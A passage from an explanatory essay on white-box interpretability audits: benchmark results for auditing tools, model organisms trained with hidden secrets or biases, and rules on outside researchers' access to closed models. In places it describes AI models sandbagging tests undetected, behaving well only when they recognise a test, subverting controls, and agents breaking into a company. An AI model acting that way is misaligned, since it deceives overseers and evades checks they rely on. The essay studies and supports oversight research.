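The gain is the difference in accuracy between the best possible predictions with and without the tool. I is the information the tool adds, measured in nats. A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds 0.005 nats can improve accuracy by at most √(0.005/2) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

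The best way to predict a yes-or-no decision is to pick the more likely answer. A tool can help only by changing how likely each answer seems, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change those likelihoods.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the tool, and the tool's output raises the probability of "yes" to 55% half the time and lowers it to 45% the other half. Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. The tool has added almost exactly 0.005 nats of information, so this gain in accuracy is as large as the limit allows.

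If the auditor already knows enough to put the probability of "yes" at 75%, and the tool moves it to 80% or 70%, the tool adds slightly more information, about 0.0067 nats. But the auditor predicts "yes" either way, so accuracy does not improve. A tool that adds very little information cannot help much, but adding more does not guarantee that it will help.

If a truthful explanation already determines what the model will decide, I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction. But the limit applies to ideal predictors, and the language models in the experiment were not ideal. A tool could have helped them by drawing their attention to a pattern that was already in the ten cases. The gain of 3 to 5 points therefore does not prove that the gradients contained new information.

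### Behaviours that nobody planted

AuditBench and Pando both used behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested white-box tools on odd behaviours that models had picked up by themselves. They collected these behaviours by running models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.

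In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, the model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The input names evidently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only one of 30 attempts when the researchers' agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the calculation unchanged.

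Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. The researchers had already run the changed prompt, so they knew the answer. In some trials Opus could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in ordinary words.

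None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two models in the main study. On Gemma, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1,294 predictions, none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

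The tools' output nearly always described both the part of the prompt that the change would affect and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected them. When that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated this in only 0.6% of cases. With randomNum, an auditor might see activity related to "maximum" and to the wrong range, but would still have to guess that the first led to the second.

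Researchers sometimes defend these tools as a source of ideas about a model's behaviour, which they can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time.

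The study was a hard test for white-box tools in one respect, because a customer of a closed model could have found the cause of every behaviour by editing the prompt and running a few queries. The study also left out interventions, the methods best suited to finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict.

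### Are planted behaviours realistic?

AuditBench and Pando use models trained to have a secret, which may not resemble models that developed a problem on their own. This difference could bias the results in either direction.

Planted behaviours may be too easy for white-box tools to find. Training on a narrow subject can leave traces of it in the activations even when the conversation is about something else. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model with a secret word. An auditor can look at the activations at the start of the model's answer and pick out any concept absent from the conversation. This method would not have worked for randomNum, because the cause was already in the prompt. Traces left by training may explain why similar tools did well in some earlier tests with planted behaviours.

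If that were the only relevant factor, real models would be even harder to audit. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to solve the real problem. Their argument assumes that the simple setting is easier in every way that matters.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) The paper found that training had damaged some of Pando's models. They kept about 86% of the original Gemma's score on a test of general conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Someone who asks a damaged model for its reasons may get nothing back, which can make black-box auditing look worse than it is.

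Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a gentler method, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may be partly due to how Zhong and colleagues trained their models. But this link is a correlation, and retraining may have changed other things.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of the resulting models with ordinary queries and, in some runs, a white-box tool as well. All three tools (honesty steering, a sparse autoencoder and the Jacobian lens) helped it find the racial bias, but steering made it less successful at finding the age bias.

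More realistic models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. A white-box tool's benchmark score therefore depends partly on the planted behaviour and the training method.

Sheshadri and colleagues also damaged some of their models by accident. An error in their data taught many of the models with the tougher secrecy training to continue past the end of an answer and write an imaginary reply from the user. In the worst case, this happened in 66% of responses to a set of test prompts. They found the error, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so it does not affect the results above.

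These results may also not hold for larger models. The models in these four studies had at most 70 billion weights, apart from one much larger model that Karvonen and colleagues used in other experiments. A more capable model might hide a behaviour better, or it might recognize a test and behave well whenever an auditor was questioning it. White-box tools would be most valuable in that situation, but none of these experiments fully reproduces it.

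### Weak tools are not the same as useless access

The 2026 results suggest that current interpretability tools add little when an AI agent is trying to discover or predict a model's behaviour. They do not show that access to internals is useless for these tasks, because each experiment tested particular tools, and the same access can support much better ones.

Pando provides direct evidence that tools with the same access to a model can differ in how much they reveal. Zhong and colleagues measured how well each tool's scores separated the facts in a model's rule from irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both gradient methods scored above 0.79, while the sparse autoencoder stayed near 0.5. In a related analysis, whether a fact was in the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but 2% for the logit lens, whose scores mostly reflected which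 fact was being scored. The researchers had the model weights for all of these tools, so the difference came from how each tool used them.

Better tools may not come quickly, though. Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 ways to improve the auditor. Its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching, and it found no new kind of useful information in the models.

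The experiments also covered only some of what auditors do with deeper access. Casper and colleagues' case rests partly on fine-tuning, which can bring out dormant abilities, and on attacks that use gradients to search for harmful inputs. None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools included either. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

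An investigator could score perfectly on these benchmarks without understanding how a model works. For example, an investigator who correctly guesses that PRISM-4 favours Russia knows what the model does but may not know which part of the network is responsible. Testing an explanation of which part is responsible would still require interventions on the network, which are impossible with access to text alone.

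Some audit questions are about a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools to investigate whether Claude models suspected they were being tested without writing that they did. Editing a prompt can't settle this, and there is no known right answer to check the tools' output against. An auditor needs access to activations to investigate it at all, but the tools have performed poorly on questions with known answers, so there is good reason not to rely heavily on their findings.

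## How access rules block or permit outside interpretability research

An auditor who wants to know whether Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down needs Claude's activations, which only Anthropic can provide. Other closed models' activations are likewise available only through their developers, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

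A slightly older model is good enough for many questions. Researchers studying how transformers store facts, for example, lose little by working on Llama. But to learn how Astra can underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it, they have to study Astra, or wait for an open model that can do the same and hope it works the same way.

### What outsiders cannot repeat

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment in which its researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The neuroscientists who commented on the work could question the researchers but could not rerun their experiments. Outsiders have since tried the method, called the Jacobian lens, on Llama 3.1 8B. Their work tests the method but neither confirms nor refutes what Anthropic found in Claude.

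Outsiders also can't assume that a finding about an open model applies to a closed one. Anthropic's swaps of this kind worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on its two larger models, even though Anthropic trained all three. The difference between Llama and Claude could well be larger. Researchers might also have to rebuild a tool designed for an ordinary stack of layers to make it work on Astra's looped layers.

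### Using a model and studying it

*Model access for third-parties*, a blog post from mid-2026, argues that closing the "model access gap" between developers' employees and outsiders should be a top priority for outside safety groups. The post is mostly about using models. A company's staff can use its best internal model for their own research, while outsiders have to use public models, which will be three to six months behind by the post's estimate.

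How much a delay costs depends on how fast models improve. Let Uplift(T) be the number of times faster someone works with the best model at time T. Outsiders whose models are δ months old are then behind by a factor of:

Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − δ)

If uplift grew exponentially, this ratio would stay constant. The post forecasts faster growth, using figures from the AI Futures forecasting model. In June 2028, AI would make insiders' software research 2.8 times as fast, and that of outsiders with a three-month lag about twice as fast, a ratio of 1.4. In May 2029, the figures would be 1,700 and 84, a ratio of about 20.

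These forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet, and the post acknowledges that they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less than it speeds up software research. The more modest conclusion, that a fixed delay matters more when progress is accelerating, depends only on the assumption about growth.

The post lists five possible causes of the gap, starting with the one it expects to be most severe:

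- Developers may never release their best models.
- They may release them months after their own staff get them.
- Safeguards may refuse outsiders' requests.
- Prices and usage limits may be prohibitive.
- Outsiders may be unable to fine-tune the models for their own work.

A developer could remove all five restrictions and still leave interpretability researchers with very little to work with. They would get the newest model on the same day as the developer's staff, at a low price and without refusals, but they could not read its activations.

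One reply to the post makes this point by separating the use of AI systems from the study of them. It argues that study mostly requires fine-tuning, access to internals and permission to prefill the model's answers. It also argues, more optimistically, that developers will increasingly want to protect their models from their own employees, so they will build interfaces that are safe even if the user is hostile, which would also make it easier to let outsiders in. That seems plausible, although a company could build a safe interface and still decide not to share it.

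### The memo on blocked research

In a March 2025 memo to the US government, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) argued for giving researchers access to study models. They complained that American developers' closed interfaces were "strangling progress" in interpretability by withholding what they call computational transparency, the ability to inspect a model's internal calculations. They treat this access as a prerequisite for interpretability, which they expect to take years more innovation than training the models did.

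The best evidence from Bau and colleagues is about reasoning models. OpenAI had deployed such models first, and Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's superior, but interpretability researchers were concentrating on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because they could access its internals. Preliminary work on reasoning models had found signs of a repeated search process that did not appear in the written reasoning.

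This is good evidence that researchers study the models they can access, but weaker evidence that they learned less as a result, since studying R1 also produces discoveries. The field missed out on knowledge of OpenAI's models in particular. OpenAI has since released gpt-oss, so researchers can now study an American reasoning model too, though not OpenAI's most capable one.

Other parts of the memo are less convincing. It compares closed AI companies to AOL, which controlled many Americans' access to the internet and then lost out to companies such as Google that made the web's contents useful. One company's decline is weak evidence of how neural networks will develop. The memo also claims that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", but the audit experiments of 2026 give little reason to believe this yet.

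Several of the memo's writers would benefit if the government followed its advice. David Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the memo asks the government to fund. Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire and Sarah Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, which both build interpretability tools. These writers are also among the people who know best what interpretability research requires.

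### The case for restriction

Developers have reasons to worry about even well-meaning outsiders. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out those reasons for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and outside evaluators, and considered only closed models. Google supported the project. They describe seven categories of risk:

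- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by inserting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets around the model's safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out by mistake.
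- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** a login still works after the evaluation has ended, and someone exploits it.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model is the example of accidental exposure that matters most for interpretability. In February 2023, Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers. The full weights then leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download them.

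Most of the other examples, such as criminals fine-tuning an open model to write malware, have little to do with outside evaluation. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents to learn from.

They combine the risks with types of access in a matrix. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means that it helps significantly, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm. These are the four types of access that interpretability researchers are most likely to request:

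| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
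| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest type of access, so researchers who want to test a mechanism face the strongest objections.

These categories, however, are too broad to settle a particular request. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, but the high rating for theft applies to copying the weights. A researcher who receives one layer's activations for a thousand prompts gets far less than the weights. "Changing internals" covers both permanent backdoors and patches that last for one run. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a single run does not affect other users, and even a permanent edit to an isolated copy would be harmless unless the copy escaped. The high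 rating for jailbreaks does fit temporary changes, because someone who can delete the pattern behind a refusal can get an answer the model would have refused to give.

The ratings measure how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an evaluator is to attack or how much the public would gain from the research. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and do not recommend a blanket restriction. They propose controls such as screening evaluators' staff, logging every session, making logins expire automatically and providing a workspace from which nobody can export files.

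### Published weights, tools and training data

Researchers who work on open weights don't need anyone's permission, and they can often build on others' expensive work. In January 2025 Goodfire announced open-source sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. A university group could use these to test what the features do without training its own autoencoders. Each autoencoder works only on the model it was made for, though, so one trained on Llama's activations is no use for studying Claude's.

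If the developer also publishes the training data, outsiders can find out where a behaviour came from. Ai2, the non-profit research institute that develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire did this using Ai2's fully open post-training data and code. Before a full training run, Goodfire predicted how the model's behaviour would change. It also traced a decline in safety to individual preference examples, which teach a model which of two answers is better, and tested changes intended to address it. Others can repeat the work because everything it used is public.

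Publishing a model's weights is by far the best arrangement for interpretability research, but it is the only one that gives the developer no control over later use. Companies that believe their models are too dangerous or too valuable to publish will not do this.

### Sending the experiment to the model

NDIF offers a compromise in which researchers send in their code and the weights stay where they are. Suppose a researcher wants to patch activations from a prompt about China into the France prompt. Using the NNsight programming library, she writes code on her own computer to run both prompts, copy the activations at the last position in layer 25 from the China run to the France run, and return the five most likely next tokens. NDIF runs the code on the machines that hold the model and sends back the five tokens. A European service, eDIF, takes the same approach.

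Bau and colleagues argue that closed developers could adopt this design too. The developer would keep its weights, monitor what the code did and limit how much data each researcher could take away.

A daily limit on how much data researchers can export could work well against theft. If Llama 3.1 405B were secret and the limit were 1 gigabyte a day, copying its 810 gigabytes of weights would take more than two years. But the limit would also make it impractical to train a sparse autoencoder elsewhere. The model has 16,384 activations per position in each layer, so the activations for a billion tokens at one layer come to about 33 terabytes, which would take about 90 years to export. Researchers would have to train the autoencoder on the host's machines. They could then export the finished dictionary in a week, since 100,000 patterns take up about 6.6 gigabytes.

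Somebody has to pay for that computing, and Bau and colleagues accept that researchers and start-ups would need sufficiently powerful secure machines. A limit on exports also gives less protection against someone who reconstructs parts of the model from its activations, because they don't need a copy of the file.

The largest obstacle is that closed developers have to agree to take part. NDIF hosts open-weight models, whose developers had already released the weights. When Bau and colleagues wrote their memo, they classed OpenAI and Anthropic as offering only "closed black-box AI". NDIF's own director claimed that its design is secure enough to protect a frontier company's secrets, but at that time it had not been tested with a closed model.

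A **secure enclave** is a hardware-protected part of a computer that runs programs without letting the machine's owner or other users see inside. A developer could load its weights into an enclave and an evaluator could load a test, and neither would see the other's material. This would keep the test questions from a developer that might train the model to pass them. An enclave can also certify which files it used, which would help auditors confirm that they had examined the right model.

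Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient before they can handle large-scale computations reliably. These drawbacks are tolerable for a fixed test that runs once, but more serious for interpretability, where a researcher may try hundreds of small experiments before knowing which one matters. The two sides also still have to agree on whether the results that leave the enclave contain a trade secret, because the enclave can't detect this.

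### Programmes for selected researchers

Developers sometimes give selected outsiders a version of a model that the public cannot use. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one participant recalled that OpenAI had shared the base version of GPT-4, from before its training as an assistant, quite freely in about 2023. Another noted that METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards before release. OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes in which their models refuse fewer requests from vetted cybersecurity researchers, but the second participant knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself.

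The post predicted that safeguards would contribute little to the gap. Several people disagreed in their replies. One researcher wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for work on controlling AI systems. Another wrote that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for hidden goals, could not get a version of Claude Fable without its restrictions on AI research.

Reducing a model's refusals helps researchers who study its behaviour, but not those who need access to its activations. Meta's 2023 programme gave researchers everything they needed for interpretability, but the model's weights leaked.

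### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also bring outside researchers to its own offices. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to do this in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

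Later that month, six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and a company could probably fulfil it without showing anyone its model's activations.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

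On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public.

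METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Withholding the architecture would seriously restrict an interpretability researcher, who can hardly trace a mechanism through a model without knowing what layers it has. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. An evaluator could therefore have excellent access to Anthropic as a company and still be unable to do interpretability research on Claude.

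METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to omit.

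Readers who trust METR can still use its conclusions. The same cuts would damage an interpretability paper much more, because its conclusion is the mechanism. If the company removed the layers, features and training details, other researchers would have little left to test.

OpenAI's programme began a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. An assessor who received all of these could do almost any kind of interpretability research.

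Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, allow METR to sample checkpoints from that run. Sampling a checkpoint means prompting an earlier version of the model, which requires no access to its internals.

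Only Goodfire's project is mainly about interpretability. Its researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so Goodfire's project may be one of the first cases.

Goodfire is using interpretability to find out what training does to a model, both in its work on OLMo and at OpenAI. Other researchers can check its account of OLMo against the published data. The OpenAI project is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use the findings to improve their models. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns there, but outsiders will have no model on which to repeat the experiments. thezvi thinks the OpenAI project looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion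 and that Goodfire turned it down, which counts in favour of Goodfire's independence.

Critics say the programme gives assessors far less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

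Conversations with staff matter for interpretability too. The writer known as janus attributed an OpenAI model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, but that training had never taken place. Janus could have avoided the mistake by asking an OpenAI engineer.

Another possible condition would bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed such a rule. It would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to find out whether discoveries transfer between models. A researcher could not compare a mechanism in Claude with one in GPT until the first project was over, and might not be free to describe that project when starting the second.

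The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic selected Accenture as its first evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An interpretability researcher with a question the companies may not welcome has no right to apply to either programme.

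### What the rules require

Outside researchers would depend less on invitations if the law or a common standard entitled them to access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to doing this. Developers sign it voluntarily to show compliance with the AI Act, and it commits them to giving outside evaluators of the most capable models "appropriate" access. As Charnock and colleagues explain, a developer may meet this requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but the code does not say what each involves in practice.

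They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to fill the gap. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | What an interpretability researcher could do |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Prompts and answers, raw chain of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training | Test behaviour, and find out when it appeared |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Measure preferences between words, and find out what the model can learn |
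| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients, the ability to change internal states, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines | Train probes and sparse autoencoders, trace circuits and run interventions |

Mechanistic interpretability therefore starts at AL3, which Charnock and colleagues describe as experimental. They consider AL2 feasible for developers now and AL1 the minimum under the code. A developer could comply with the code, as they read it, without giving outside researchers any access to activations.

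Researchers define these levels differently. Hurel and colleagues also use the names AL1 to AL3, but their AL2 includes selected activations, and they put the raw chain of thought in AL2 instead of AL1. An evaluator whose contract grants "AL2 access" might be able to train a probe under one definition but not the other.

The code's standard of best practice is also slow to change because it depends on what developers themselves accept, which Charnock and colleagues summarize as the best ways to assess and reduce serious risks. If no developer gives evaluators activations, withholding them remains consistent with best practice. Each developer that shares them, as OpenAI has begun to do with Goodfire, makes it a little harder for others to call such access experimental.

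The code is more concrete about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty business days is enough to train some probes and test a few mechanisms, especially with tools that already work on the model. It is very little time for researchers who have to build those tools first, so Charnock and colleagues would allow more than 20 days at AL3.

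AEF-1, a more flexible standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to Charnock and colleagues. If an evaluation is about whether a model represents that it is being tested, sufficient access has to include activations. But the standard sets conditions for evaluations that are taking place and gives nobody the right to start one. It therefore helps interpretability researchers only when the developer has already accepted their question, and a developer can still refuse a question it would rather not have answered.

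Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a developer that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

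The article does not mention activations or weights, but "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough that the Commission could reasonably ask for them. If the Commission appointed an interpretability researcher, she might get deeper access to a closed model than any company has offered voluntarily. However, she would be answering the Commission's questions and would have to keep the developer's trade secrets confidential. Other researchers might learn that the model had failed to comply with the law but not see the mechanism she had found.
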